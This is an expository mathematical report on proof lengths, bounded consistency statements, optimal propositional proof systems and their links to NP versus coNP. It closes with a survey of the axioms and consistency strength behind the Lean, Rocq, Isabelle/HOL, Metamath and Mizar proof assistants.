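The translations for Ramsey's theorem and weak König's lemma turn a proof that uses both principles into a proof in RCA₀, and then into one in IΣ₁, with only polynomial growth. Removing the infinite sets, paths and colourings therefore lengthens proofs comparatively little. The tower-sized growth appears only when we remove Σ₁ induction, which is a principle about numbers alone.

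How much a proof grows in translation affects what a reader has to trust. If the growth is polynomial and the polynomial is not too large, a program can write out the proof in the weaker theory. A checker can then verify that proof, so the reader doesn't have to trust the conservation theorem or the translating program.

When proof length grows like a tower of exponentials, we may know only that a PRA-proof exists. PRA proves that IΣ₁ is conservative over it, so someone who accepts only PRA can conclude from a short IΣ₁-proof of a sentence A that PRA proves A. To conclude that A is true, they must also assume that what PRA proves is true, which PRA does not prove in general.

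## Bounded consistency statements and the question of a best proof system

A theory T such as PA or ZFC does not prove its own consistency, but for each number n it proves the sentence Con_T(n), which expresses that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. T can prove Con_T(n) by going through all strings of at most n symbols, but the length of that proof is exponential in n. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T also has proofs of Con_T(n) of length polynomial in n. Pudlák proved in 1986 that it does, although, as he notes in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), the analogy with Gödel's second theorem suggests that it does not.

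### The short proof

Suppose that T has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences. The proof uses partial truth definitions, which define truth only for formulas up to a certain depth. For each n, T proves Con_T(n) in five steps:

1. T has a formula that defines truth for all formulas of depth at most n. Its length is polynomial in n if each level of the definition mentions the level below only once.
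2. T proves that each of its axioms is true. For a particular axiom A, "A is true" is equivalent to A itself.
3. T proves that the rules of inference preserve truth.
4. Let R(x) be the formula "every formula in a proof of at most x symbols and depth at most n is true". T proves R(0) and "R(x) → R(x + 1)", so it reaches R(n) in n further steps.
5. T proves that 0 = 1 is not true. A proof of at most n symbols contains no formula deeper than n, so by R(n) it does not end in 0 = 1.

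Each step takes a polynomial number of symbols. The argument does not give a proof of Con(T), because the truth definition grows with n and no single formula of T defines truth at every depth.

PA has infinitely many induction axioms, so it cannot carry out step 2 one axiom at a time. But it can apply induction to the truth definition to prove that all induction axioms of depth at most n are true. Pudlák's theorem also holds for ZF.

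For theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák later reduced the length to a constant times n. He explains in his 1998 chapter that T can prove the basic properties of truth for formulas of depth d in only about d² symbols, and that any contradiction with a proof of n symbols has another proof whose formulas have depth about √n. T can reach R(n) in about (log n)² symbols instead of n steps, using the same kind of lemmas that reached a tower of 2s.

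### The lower bound and the second incompleteness theorem

Friedman had already shown that every T-proof of Con_T(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. The sentence Con_T(n) has only about log n symbols, since we write n in binary.

This bound follows from the true sentence G_n, which expresses that G_n has no T-proof of at most n symbols. If it had one, T could verify that proof, and so derive a contradiction, in about n^k symbols for a fixed k. T can prove this for all n at once, so it has a very short proof of "if Con_T(n^k), then G_n". A T-proof of Con_T(n^k) must therefore have at least nearly n symbols, or else G_n would have a proof of at most n symbols. Setting m = n^k gives a lower bound of about m^(1/k) on the length of T-proofs of Con_T(m).

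Pudlák improved the lower bound to a constant times n/(log n)² for proofs that use a rule for naming an object already proved to exist. The upper bound under the same rule is a constant times n, so the two differ by a factor of about (log n)².

The second incompleteness theorem follows. If T proved Con(T), which states that Con_T(x) holds for every x, then T could prove each Con_T(n) by substituting n for x, using about log n symbols. For large n, this is less than the lower bound of n^ε.

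We also get the stronger result that T cannot prove "if I(x), then Con_T(x)" for any property I that T proves to hold for 0 and to pass from x to x + 1. T proves I(n) in about (log n)² symbols, so if it also proved this statement, it would have proofs of Con_T(n) shorter than the lower bound allows. ACA₀ does prove a statement of this kind about PA, using the property J from the previous section, but no theory of the usual kind proves one about itself.

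### Bounded consistency of a stronger theory

Now let S be stronger than T, for example with T = PA and S = ZFC. PA proves each Con_ZFC(n) by exhaustive search, but the argument with partial truth definitions does not work in PA, because PA cannot prove that the axioms of ZFC are true. Nobody knows whether PA has short proofs of these statements by some other method.

Pudlák conjectures that for every theory T there is a consistent theory S such that no polynomial in n bounds the length of T's shortest proofs of Con_S(n). A more specific conjecture is that this holds for every S that proves Con(T). If so, when T is PA, S could be PA plus Con(PA). Pudlák models these conjectures on the corollary of Gödel's theorem that no theory proves the consistency of all other consistent theories.

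Short proofs of bounded consistency can be chained. Suppose that T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), and S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_U(n) for a third theory U. If U had a contradiction of n symbols, S could verify it and combine this with its proof of Con_U(n) to derive a contradiction in polynomially many symbols. T has a short proof that S has no contradiction of that length, so T also has short proofs of Con_U(n). Therefore, if every theory had short proofs of the bounded consistency of the theory obtained by adding its consistency statement, PA would have short proofs of the bounded consistency of PA + Con(PA), of that theory plus its own consistency statement, and so on.

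Being stronger than T is not enough to make the proofs long. Let T have finitely many axioms and let U be any theory that extends it, however strong. Pavel Hrubeš found a true Π1 sentence φ that U does not prove, although T has polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T plus φ. The sentence φ expresses the following:

"For every U-proof of this sentence with m symbols, there is a T-proof of its negation with at most 2^m symbols."

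Here a proof is a string of 0s and 1s. T can check the roughly n strings of at most log n symbols and verify that none is a U-proof of φ. Suppose T had a proof of "not φ" with at most n symbols. Every U-proof of φ has more than log n symbols, so this T-proof would be short enough to make φ true. T would then prove both φ and "not φ" in polynomially many symbols, but its short proof of its own bounded consistency rules this out. Since φ is a new axiom, T plus φ has noncomputable speedup over T, so even a speedup of that size does not make the bounded consistency statements hard to prove.

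If Pudlák's conjecture is true, some theories with infinitely many axioms do not even have short proofs of their own bounded consistency. Pudlák credits Fedor Pakhomov with raising this problem. Take theories T and S for which the conjecture holds, and add to T the axiom "w does not code an S-proof of a contradiction" for every number w. A polynomial-length proof in the new theory can use only polynomially many of these axioms, and T proves each of them by a short calculation. So if the new theory had short proofs of its own bounded consistency, T would have short proofs of the same statements and could use them to derive Con_S(n) in polynomial length, contradicting the choice of T and S.

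We know very little without such assumptions. Joosten (2006), in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*, calls a theory a fast consistency prover if it has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent S whose axioms a program can recognise in polynomial time. Nobody has ruled out that even Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, is one. So it could have short proofs of the bounded consistency of ZFC with the strongest large-cardinal axioms. This seems absurd, but proving that no theory is a fast consistency prover would also prove P ≠ NP.

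### Propositional proof systems

The connection with P and NP comes from propositional logic. A tautology is a propositional formula that is true for all truth values of its variables. We can check this with a truth table, but a formula with n variables needs 2^n rows. In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a propositional proof system as any polynomial-time program that outputs a tautology on every input string and outputs each tautology on at least one string. A string on which the program outputs τ counts as a proof of τ. The sequent calculus fits this definition if the program outputs some trivial tautology on every string that is not a proof. So does ZFC, if we count a ZFC-proof of "τ is a tautology" as a proof of τ.

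Cook and Reckhow showed that some system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exactly when NP = coNP. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check quickly, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. Recognising tautologies is among the hardest problems in coNP. A short proof is a certificate that a formula is a tautology, and any quick way of checking such certificates is a proof system. Since P = NP would imply NP = coNP, showing that no system has short proofs of all tautologies would prove that P ≠ NP.

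A proof system X simulates a system Y if every tautology with a Y-proof of n symbols has an X-proof whose length is at most polynomial in n. X p-simulates Y if a program can translate each Y-proof into an X-proof of the same tautology in polynomial time. X is optimal if it simulates every other system, and p-optimal if it p-simulates every other system. Nobody knows whether either kind exists, though most researchers expect that neither does.

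### One theory and one system

Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák proved in 1989 that an optimal proof system exists exactly when there is a fast consistency prover. *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019) gives the version for theories with finitely many axioms. Both directions of the proof use a weak theory of arithmetic, here called B, which can verify computations but proves little else.

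Suppose that T is a fast consistency prover. Let X be the system in which a proof of τ is a T-proof of "τ is a tautology". To show that X simulates an arbitrary system Y, we take a Y-proof of τ with m symbols and proceed as follows:

1. Let S be B plus the axiom "Y produces only tautologies". This axiom is true, so S is consistent.
2. S verifies the Y-proof in polynomially many symbols and concludes that τ is a tautology.
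3. If τ were not a tautology, some truth values would make it false. S could verify this too, which would give a contradiction in S of length polynomial in m.
4. T can carry out this argument, and it has a short proof that S has no contradiction of that length. So T has a proof of "τ is a tautology" whose length is polynomial in m.

T does not have to prove that Y is sound in general. It needs only the bounded consistency of a theory that assumes so.

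For the other direction, suppose that X is an optimal system, and let T be B plus the axiom "X produces only tautologies". Given a consistent theory S, we can write Con_S(n) as a tautology c_n of polynomial size. Its variables stand for the bits of a possible S-proof with n symbols, and the formula expresses that these bits do not code a proof of a contradiction. Now let Y be X with every c_n added as an axiom. Each c_n has a one-line proof in Y, so it has a polynomial-length proof in X because X is optimal. In T, we can verify this X-proof, conclude that c_n is a tautology, and derive Con_S(n). T is therefore a fast consistency prover.

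The theorem implies that if an optimal proof system exists, then there is a finite list of axioms, with a proof checker, that never needs replacing for proving tautologies. New axioms might still shorten the proofs, but by no more than a polynomial. If no optimal system exists, then for every checker there is a stronger theory that proves some tautologies in far fewer symbols.

An optimal system would not contradict Gödel's noncomputable speedup, because a short expression in arithmetic can denote a googolplex, whereas the tautology c_n has to contain a separate variable for each bit of the possible proof. An optimal system might not be useful in practice, because the polynomial may be different for each rival system and could have an enormous degree or coefficients.

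A version for p-optimal systems concerns trust in the checker more directly. Khaniki (2019), in *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain*, records that a p-optimal system exists exactly when some theory T can prove, for every propositional proof system Y, that some polynomial-time description of Y produces only tautologies. To see one direction, suppose X is p-optimal and take T as above. A program translates Y-proofs into X-proofs, and running X on the translations gives the same tautologies as Y. T proves that this combined program is sound because its output always comes from X. But T may be unable to prove that the combined program agrees with Y, and the translating program may be unknown.

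### A best system could still need long proofs

If NP = coNP, some system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies, and this system is optimal. Krajíček and Pudlák proved in the 1989 paper that the weaker assumption NEXP = coNEXP, the same equation for exponential time, is also enough. So if no optimal system exists, then P ≠ NP, NP ≠ coNP and NEXP ≠ coNEXP. But nobody has shown that P ≠ NP, or even NP ≠ coNP, would rule out an optimal system.

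An optimal system only has to be about as good as every other system, and all of them might need exponentially long proofs for some tautologies. Harry Buhrman and colleagues constructed an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about a fixed set in a single step, relative to which no optimal system exists. Oleg Verbitsky constructed another, relative to which optimal systems exist even though NP ≠ coNP. Many proof methods in complexity theory work just as well when every program has access to the same oracle, so those methods can prove neither that optimal systems exist nor that their existence implies NP = coNP.

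Joosten identified the extra condition that would make the two questions the same. For a fast consistency prover, the polynomial that bounds the proofs of Con_S(n) may depend on S. The extra condition is that a single polynomial p works for every S, with the bound p(n^l) when checking an axiom of S takes time of order n^l. A theory that meets this condition exists exactly when NP = coNP. Such a theory gives short proofs of all tautologies by the following argument. Let S be B plus the axiom "τ is a tautology". Checking the axioms of S takes equally little time for every τ. If τ were not a tautology, S would have a contradiction of length polynomial in the length of τ, so a short proof of the bounded consistency of S gives a short proof that τ is a tautology. Without the uniform bound, the polynomial could be different for each τ, and the argument would give no common bound on the lengths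 of the proofs.

Joosten also observed that an optimal system would have short proofs of every family of tautologies that a program can recognise in polynomial time, because we can add such a family to the system as axioms and the optimal system simulates the extended one. If an optimal system exists and NP ≠ coNP, there are hard tautologies, but no efficient program could pick out an infinite family of them. In weak systems, by contrast, logicians prove lower bounds for explicit families.

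### When a program can only list the axioms

Joosten proved, without any assumption from complexity theory, that no theory is best in a wider class. This class includes theories whose axioms a program can list, even if no program can decide whether a given formula is an axiom. For every sound theory T in this class, there is another sound theory S such that the length of T's shortest proof of Con_S(n) eventually exceeds every computable bound.

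Joosten takes as the axioms of S all the theorems of T, together with axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. Let h be a fast-growing computable function, and let D(n) be the sentence "this sentence has no T-proof of at most h(n) symbols". By Gödel's argument, D(n) is true, and all its T-proofs are longer than h(n). Suppose D(n) did have a T-proof of at most h(n) symbols. Then "D(n) has a T-proof of at most h(n) symbols" would be a theorem of T and therefore an axiom of S, with a one-line proof in S however long its T-proof was. The axioms about the truth of T's theorems would then give D(n), so S would have a contradiction in roughly n symbols. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that Con_S(n) implies D(n), up to a constant factor in n. Any T-proof of Con_S(n) must therefore be nearly as long as the shortest T-proof of D(n).

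The argument does not work for theories whose axioms a program can check quickly. If S is such a theory, T can always prove Con_S(n) by checking every string of at most n symbols, which gives an exponential upper bound on the length of the shortest proof. Craig's trick from the beginning of this report would make the axioms of S easy to check by attaching a T-proof to each one, but each axiom would then be at least as long as its proof, and the contradiction in S would no longer be short. So Joosten's theorem does not apply to proof checkers, which need to recognise axioms quickly.

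### Hard statements from unprovable ones

If no optimal system exists, we can get hard statements from any unprovable sentence. Monroe (2023) shows this in *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard*, and credits Pudlák with an independent proof. If a theory T has no proofs of Con_S(n) of length polynomial in n, and φ is any sentence that the theory S does not prove, then T also has no polynomial-length proofs of "φ has no S-proof of at most n symbols". Everything follows from a contradiction, so an S-proof of 0 = 1 slightly shorter than n symbols would give an S-proof of φ with at most n symbols. A proof that φ has no short S-proof therefore also shows that S has no short proof of a contradiction.

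Monroe applies this to Chaitin's theorem. A long string x of coin tosses almost certainly has no program half its length, but S cannot prove this about any sufficiently long x. The tautologies expressing that S has no short proof of this statement about x would therefore be hard for T, and we could generate them by tossing coins. But the randomness of x contributes nothing to the difficulty, since the same argument works with 0 = 1 in place of the statement about x.

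An earlier paper, Monroe's *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* (2009), relates the question to the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts. The bounded version claims that a machine that can guess will not halt within t steps, whatever guesses it makes. Monroe proved that no p-optimal system exists exactly when every program that confirms all true claims of this kind is slow for at least one machine that never halts, meaning that no polynomial in t bounds its running time on that machine. In that case, we could speed up the program by adding that machine as a special case, but the improved program would be slow for another one, so there would be no best program.

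In *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories*, Monroe (2025) tried to determine which axioms φ give a theory T plus φ that T cannot p-simulate. Monroe argues that T p-simulates T plus φ if an efficient translation turns formulas of T plus φ into formulas of T and theorems into theorems, which strengthens a result of Emil Jeřábek. Monroe also claims that T proves that it p-simulates T plus φ exactly when T proves that such a translation exists.

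I do not think the proof of this second claim works. It goes from "for every b, T proves ψ for all numbers up to b" to "T proves ψ for all numbers". The sentences Con_T(n) are a counterexample, because T proves each of them but does not prove Con(T). Monroe has withdrawn an earlier claim that the result settles whether a p-optimal system exists. Freund and Pakhomov's result also makes the second claim doubtful. PA has short proofs of the bounded consistency of PA plus slow consistency, although PA does not prove slow consistency. The second claim would fail if PA can prove that the resulting p-simulation works.

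### Search problems and a claim about NP

Pudlák also proposes a finite counterpart to the fast-growing functions that limit what a theory proves to exist. When all the answers are short, we can compare how hard they are to find instead of how large they are. In a total search problem, every input has a short answer that a program can check quickly. One example is finding a factor of a composite number. Pudlák conjectures that for every theory T, some total search problem is harder than all those that T can prove total, meaning that no polynomial-time program can solve it using solutions to them. Equivalently, there is no hardest total search problem. He gives several arguments for this but admits that belief in a conjecture is "based on subjective feelings".

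Khaniki constructed an oracle relative to which every total search problem has a polynomial-time solution, but no optimal proof system exists. Relative to this oracle, Pudlák's conjecture about proof systems is true and his conjecture about search problems is false. Any proof that the first conjecture implies the second must therefore use methods that do not work with every oracle.

In the April 2026 preprint *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes*, Kolář argues that Gödel's theorem makes the definition of NP unsatisfiable. For a theory T, Kolář considers the set of sentences φ that have a T-proof of at most |φ|^k symbols, where |φ| is the length of φ. This set is in NP because a program can check such proofs in polynomial time. Kolář concludes that the definition of NP requires a sentence to have a short proof exactly when it is true, which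 Gödel's theorem rules out. But the definition requires only that a sentence be in the set exactly when it has a short proof. Kolář grants that this holds trivially, so there is no contradiction.

The preprint's Lean proof does not help with this problem. It shows that no checker that accepts only valid T-proofs can have all true arithmetical sentences as its theorems, which is a form of Gödel's first theorem. Kolář acknowledges that the identification with NP is an interpretation that Lean has not checked. Kolář also states that the tautologies for Con_T(n) need proofs of more than polynomial length in the system based on T, which contradicts Pudlák's upper bound, quoted in the preprint. The proofs are polynomial in the length of the tautology, though long compared with the arithmetical sentence, which has about log n symbols. We can therefore set the claim about NP aside.

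### Gödel's letter on finding proofs

An optimal proof system would have a fairly short proof of any statement that has a short proof in some other system, but it would not guarantee that anyone could find that proof. Gödel asked in his 1956 letter to von Neumann how fast the best machine could decide whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of at most n symbols.

Buss's lecture includes a translation of the letter. Gödel wrote that if the time grew only like n or n², a machine could completely replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. One would choose n so large that there would be no point in thinking further about the problem if the machine found no proof.

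Gödel gave two reasons for thinking such a machine possible. The only lower bound he could see was a constant times n, and other finite problems had turned out to need far fewer steps than an exhaustive search. For example, the law of quadratic reciprocity gives a fast way to decide whether a number is a square modulo a prime. He also asked about testing whether a number is prime, which we now know how to do in polynomial time.

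Buss proved Gödel's lower bound in 1995, for Turing machines with any fixed number of tapes. The proof resembles the construction of G_n. Suppose a machine M correctly decides whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Buss writes a formula F expressing that M does not accept F within δn steps, for a small constant δ. If M accepted F that quickly, F would be false and so would have no proof, contradicting the correctness of M. So M does not accept F within δn steps, and F is true. Buss then shows that F has a proof of at most n symbols, so M must accept F, but takes more than δn steps.

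The hard part is describing δn steps of a computation in only n symbols. Buss divides the tapes into blocks of about log n symbols and represents the contents of each block by a single expression, so the proof has to describe the machine only about once every log n steps. For machines that can guess, he obtained a lower bound of about n/log n, which Cook had conjectured in a letter to the logician Hao Wang.

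These lower bounds are far below the exponential time that exhaustive search takes. No one has proved a lower bound that rules out the n² time that Gödel thought possible.

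## Lean, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and other proof assistants: the axioms behind each checker

Every proof assistant fixes a theory, and if its checker works correctly, it accepts only theorems of that theory. The theories behind the main systems range from much weaker than ZFC to much stronger, so two assistants can accept the same theorem under quite different assumptions.

### What a kernel checks

Hardly anyone writes a complete formal proof by hand. A Lean user writes commands such as `omega`, and a program called the elaborator turns them into a fully detailed proof. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that proof step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. A correct kernel rejects any faulty proof the elaborator produces, but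 it cannot detect a definition that differs from what the user meant.

In HOL Light, the kernel is about 400 lines of code with ten rules of inference, and no other part of the program can create a theorem. Lean and Rocq work differently, because they treat propositions as types. Every expression in these systems has a type. For example, 3 has the type Nat of natural numbers. A proof of P is an expression of type P, and a proof of P → Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so modus ponens is applying that function to a proof of P. A proof of "for all x, A(x)" is a function that returns a proof of A(n) for each n. To check a proof, the kernel computes the type of the expression and compares it with the theorem.

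The kernel also calculates while it compares types. As in Burel's deduction modulo, these calculations do not appear in the written proof, and the reader has to trust the rules they follow.

Kernels have had bugs too. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages because different versions are unlikely to share a bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The strictest procedure in Lean's reference manual exports the finished proof to a file and replays it through Lean's kernel, an external checker or both.

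### From simple type theory to Tarski–Grothendieck set theory

HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL use simple type theory. The theory starts with a type of truth values and an infinite type, and for any two types it adds the type of functions from one to the other. A set of numbers is a function from numbers to truth values, so the theory also has sets of sets of numbers, and so on. It includes every Zᵢ and therefore proves each Con(Zᵢ). HOL Light's axioms are extensionality, choice and infinity.

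ZFC proves that this theory is consistent. We interpret the infinite type as the set of natural numbers and each function type as the set of all functions between the corresponding sets. Each of these sets appears after finitely many uses of the power set operation, and ZFC can collect them all into one set, which gives a model. In a Lean community chat thread (Hanson 2025, *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs*), the mathematician Timothy Chow suggested that HOL Light is equal in strength to bounded Zermelo set theory, though he called this impression "vague and quite possibly incorrect". His impression was correct, since logicians have long known that bounded Zermelo set theory is equiconsistent with simple type theory. Bounded Zermelo set theory lacks ZFC's axiom of replacement and forms subsets only with formulas whose quantifiers range over given sets. Isabelle/HOL also allows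 overloaded definitions, but Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu proved that these add no new theorems in the original language.

Metamath's checker has no built-in logic. It verifies only that each step substitutes expressions correctly into earlier statements, and each library states its own axioms. The main library states the ZFC axioms and derives almost everything from them. A small part uses a stronger axiom, similar to Mizar's. The library lists the axioms each theorem depends on.

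Mizar's axiom involves inaccessible cardinals. An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if it cannot be reached from below in either of two ways:

- If a set has fewer than κ elements, so does the set of its subsets.
- If fewer than κ sets each have fewer than κ elements, their union also has fewer than κ elements.

If κ is an inaccessible cardinal, the sets we can build from the empty set in κ stages by repeatedly taking power sets form a model of ZFC. So ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves Con(ZFC), and ZFC alone, if consistent, cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists. Mizar uses Tarski–Grothendieck set theory, whose main axiom implies that there is an inaccessible cardinal above every cardinal.

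Lean and Rocq get their strength from combining universes, which are types whose elements are types, with a rule that a statement about all the types in a universe is still an ordinary proposition. In Martin-Löf type theory, on which the proof assistant Agda builds, such a statement belongs to a higher universe. In the thread that Hanson started, Jeremy Avigad credits Solomon Feferman with showing that this theory, even with universes, is only as strong as ATR₀, which is weaker than second-order arithmetic.

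Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that Rocq's type theory with a choice axiom and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals have interleaving strengths, with each additional universe corresponding to about one more inaccessible cardinal. Rocq doesn't include this choice axiom by default, so a Rocq proof that adds no axioms assumes less.

| System | Assumptions | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf type theory | universes, no added axioms | ATR₀ |
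| HOL Light, Isabelle/HOL | extensionality, choice, infinity | bounded Zermelo set theory |
| Metamath's main library | ZFC for almost all theorems | ZFC |
| Rocq with classical choice | universes | ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals, for each n |
| Lean | universes and three axioms | ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals, for each n |
| Mizar | Tarski–Grothendieck set theory | inaccessible cardinals above every cardinal |

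### Lean's axioms and universes

Lean's standard axioms are:

- Propositional extensionality: if P and Q imply each other, then P = Q.
- Soundness of quotients: if we form a new type by identifying certain elements, those elements become equal in it.
- Choice: from a proof that a type has an element, we get a particular element.

Lean's three standard axioms are propositional extensionality, quotient soundness and choice. Together they imply that every proposition is true or false. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, and according to Xataka, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 uses only these three.

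A list of the axioms a Lean proof uses is a poor guide to the proof's logical strength, because universes are part of Lean's rules and do not appear in the list. Hanson points out that a fully constructive Lean proof of Con(PA) would use no axioms by this count, although PA does not prove Con(PA).

The lowest universe, Prop, contains the propositions. Type 0 contains ordinary types such as Nat and the real numbers, Type 1 contains Type 0, and so on without end. A universe that contained itself would lead to a contradiction.

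Lean can construct a model of ZFC using Type 1. Werner's construction represents a set as a tree, which consists of a type A from Type 0 and a tree for each element of A. These smaller trees represent the set's members, so the empty set is the tree whose type A has no elements. Two trees count as equal if each member of either one equals some member of the other. The type of all such trees belongs to Type 1, and Lean proves that it satisfies the axioms of ZFC. Lean therefore proves Con(ZFC). With further universes, it constructs models of ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal, with two, and so on.

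### Carneiro's model and the list of axioms behind it

Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean is consistent if, for each n, ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals is consistent, a result that Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, recalls. The proof interprets Lean's types as sets:

1. A proposition is the empty set if it is false and a set with one element if it is true. All proofs of a true proposition are therefore the same object.
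2. The type of functions from A to B is the set of all functions between the corresponding sets.
3. Each universe above Prop consists of the sets below an inaccessible cardinal.

Step 3 needs inaccessible cardinals because a universe has to be closed under Lean's constructions. Given a type A in the universe and, for each element x of A, a type B(x) in the universe, Lean can form the type of functions that send each x to an element of B(x). If the sizes of the types B(x) could approach the size of the universe, this function type might not fit inside it. The second condition on inaccessible cardinals rules this out.

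If Lean proved a contradiction, the proof would mention only finitely many universes, so it could be interpreted in ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Under that interpretation the proof would denote an element of the empty set, so that theory would also be inconsistent.

The set theory that matches Lean therefore has an infinite list of axioms: "there is at least one inaccessible cardinal", "there are at least two", and so on. The single axiom "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals" implies every axiom on the list, but it is stronger. With it, we can prove that the list theory is consistent:

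1. For every n, there is an inaccessible cardinal with exactly n others below it. The sets below it form a model of ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals, so that theory is consistent. One proof covers all n.
2. A contradiction in the list theory would use only finitely many axioms from the list, and so would already be a contradiction in ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals for some n.
3. By step 1, there is no such contradiction.

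If the list theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by the second incompleteness theorem. It does prove the consistency of ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals for each particular n, just as PA proves each Con_PA(n) but not Con(PA).

The sources do not always distinguish the list of axioms, one for each n, from the single axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro's result is about each n separately, and Rute (2025), in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, writes out the list. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, describe their set theory as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. But their proof needs the list, because it uses the fact that each theorem of their set theory already follows from ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for some n. With the single axiom, their main theorem would be false,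 because ZFC with that axiom proves the consistency of ZFC with the list, and Lean does not.

### Equiconsistency and arithmetic theorems

Two theories are equiconsistent if a contradiction in either would give a contradiction in the other. Equiconsistent theories can still prove different theorems, including false ones. Bresolin and Mamino give the example of ZFC and ZFC plus the negation of Con(ZFC), which are equiconsistent although the second proves a sentence that is false if ZFC is consistent.

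They imagine a mathematician who accepts ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals and is shown a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. If the conjecture were a Π1 sentence, Lean's consistency would be enough to show it is true, as it is for the sentences G_n. Fermat's last theorem is a Π1 sentence, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to one. But no calculation could refute the claim that there is always a larger pair of twin primes, so a consistent theory could prove the conjecture even if it were false.

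Bresolin and Mamino close this gap. They prove that Lean and the list theory have exactly the same theorems in the language of second-order arithmetic:

- Suppose the list theory proves φ, using n inaccessible cardinals. Lean constructs a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals out of trees, and φ is true in it. Lean can match the model's natural numbers one for one with the elements of Nat, and the model's sets of numbers with Lean's sets of numbers. So φ is true of Nat as well. Bresolin and Mamino checked this transfer from the model to Nat in Lean.
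- Suppose Lean proves φ. In Carneiro's interpretation, the proof denotes an element of the set that stands for φ, so this set is not empty. Working through the structure of φ, one shows that the set is non-empty only if φ is true of the natural numbers in set theory.

It is essential that the model's numbers match Nat, because Lean can also construct a model of ZFC plus the negation of Con(ZFC). That model has extra "numbers", one of which codes a supposed proof of a contradiction, so arithmetical sentences that are true in it can be false of Nat.

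In Rute's thread, James Hanson argued that the agreement extends well beyond arithmetic, to any structure that ZFC can define and prove unique up to a unique isomorphism. Proofs may use Lean's choice axiom freely, but the agreement does not cover theorems whose statements mention an object obtained from it.

These results are about Lean as Carneiro described it in 2019. Lean 4, the current version, has since added more general inductive types and a rule that makes a record equal to the record built from its own fields. Carneiro notes that the 2019 proof therefore no longer applies directly, although work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Lean 4's place in the table depends on the expectation that the remaining changes add no strength.

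### Counting universes

No single proof uses the full list of axioms. In another chat thread, *Theory of Lean with n universes* (Rute, 2024), Carneiro gave a simple way to get a tighter bound on the axioms a given proof needs. If we change the kernel to report an error whenever it meets a universe above the nth, any proof it still accepts translates into a proof in ZFC plus n inaccessible cardinals, give or take one or two.

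A kernel with a fixed number of universes can express statements that it cannot prove. For example, with 18 universes, Lean can state that ZFC plus 20 inaccessible cardinals is consistent, but cannot prove it. The real kernel has the same limitation on a larger scale, because a computer can represent only finitely many universe levels. Carneiro believed the limit was around 2^21, or about two million.

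François Dorais objected that the kernel might use higher universes that aren't visible in the proof, since a proposition belongs to Prop whatever universes its proof uses. Carneiro replied that the count must include the universes in every step the kernel takes to verify the proof, including its calculations, as well as those in the written expression. By that count, any proof of Con(ZFC) needs Type 1.

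Counting universe levels overstates what ordinary mathematics needs. Rute recalled that mathlib never goes beyond about four levels, and the number theorist Kevin Buzzard remembered that an earlier program of Carneiro's reported that a statement about the empty set needed five. The count can be too high because a library lemma may mention a high universe for convenience, and everything that uses the lemma inherits it. Counting also cannot show that a theorem needs less than ZFC.

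Carneiro suggested interpreting the higher universes as sets below cardinals that satisfy only the first condition for inaccessibility. ZFC proves that such cardinals exist. But the resulting universes lack some function types, which Lean uses everywhere. Even the definition of a group involves a function that takes types as input.

Hanson proposed another substitute, which uses forcing to get a sequence of sets that behave almost like universes, without affecting the statement to be proved. With these sets, forming a function type sometimes moves it up one level, whereas in a true universe it would stay at the same level. Some mathlib proofs might still work despite this difference and so translate into ZFC, but Hanson was not hopeful that the method would work in practice. Carneiro considers it an open research question how to count universes so that ordinary theorems need zero.

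### Fermat's last theorem and Friedman's conjecture

A formal proof can assume more than the mathematics needs, as Fermat's last theorem shows. Andrew Wiles's proof uses étale cohomology, a tool from algebraic geometry that Alexander Grothendieck first developed with universes, each of which requires an inaccessible cardinal. This led to claims that Wiles's proof depends on inaccessible cardinals. In Hanson's thread, Buzzard calls this a false rumour. Long before Wiles, Pierre Deligne had developed within ZFC the part of the theory that number theorists need. He took a limit over a set, where Grothendieck had taken it over a collection too large to be a set, and showed that the answer is the same.

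Buzzard is leading a formalization of Fermat's last theorem in Lean and says it will use inaccessible cardinals "because of the nature of the software". A reader who accepts that Lean is consistent can still conclude that the theorem is true, since it is a Π1 sentence. But the formalization will not by itself show that ZFC proves the theorem.

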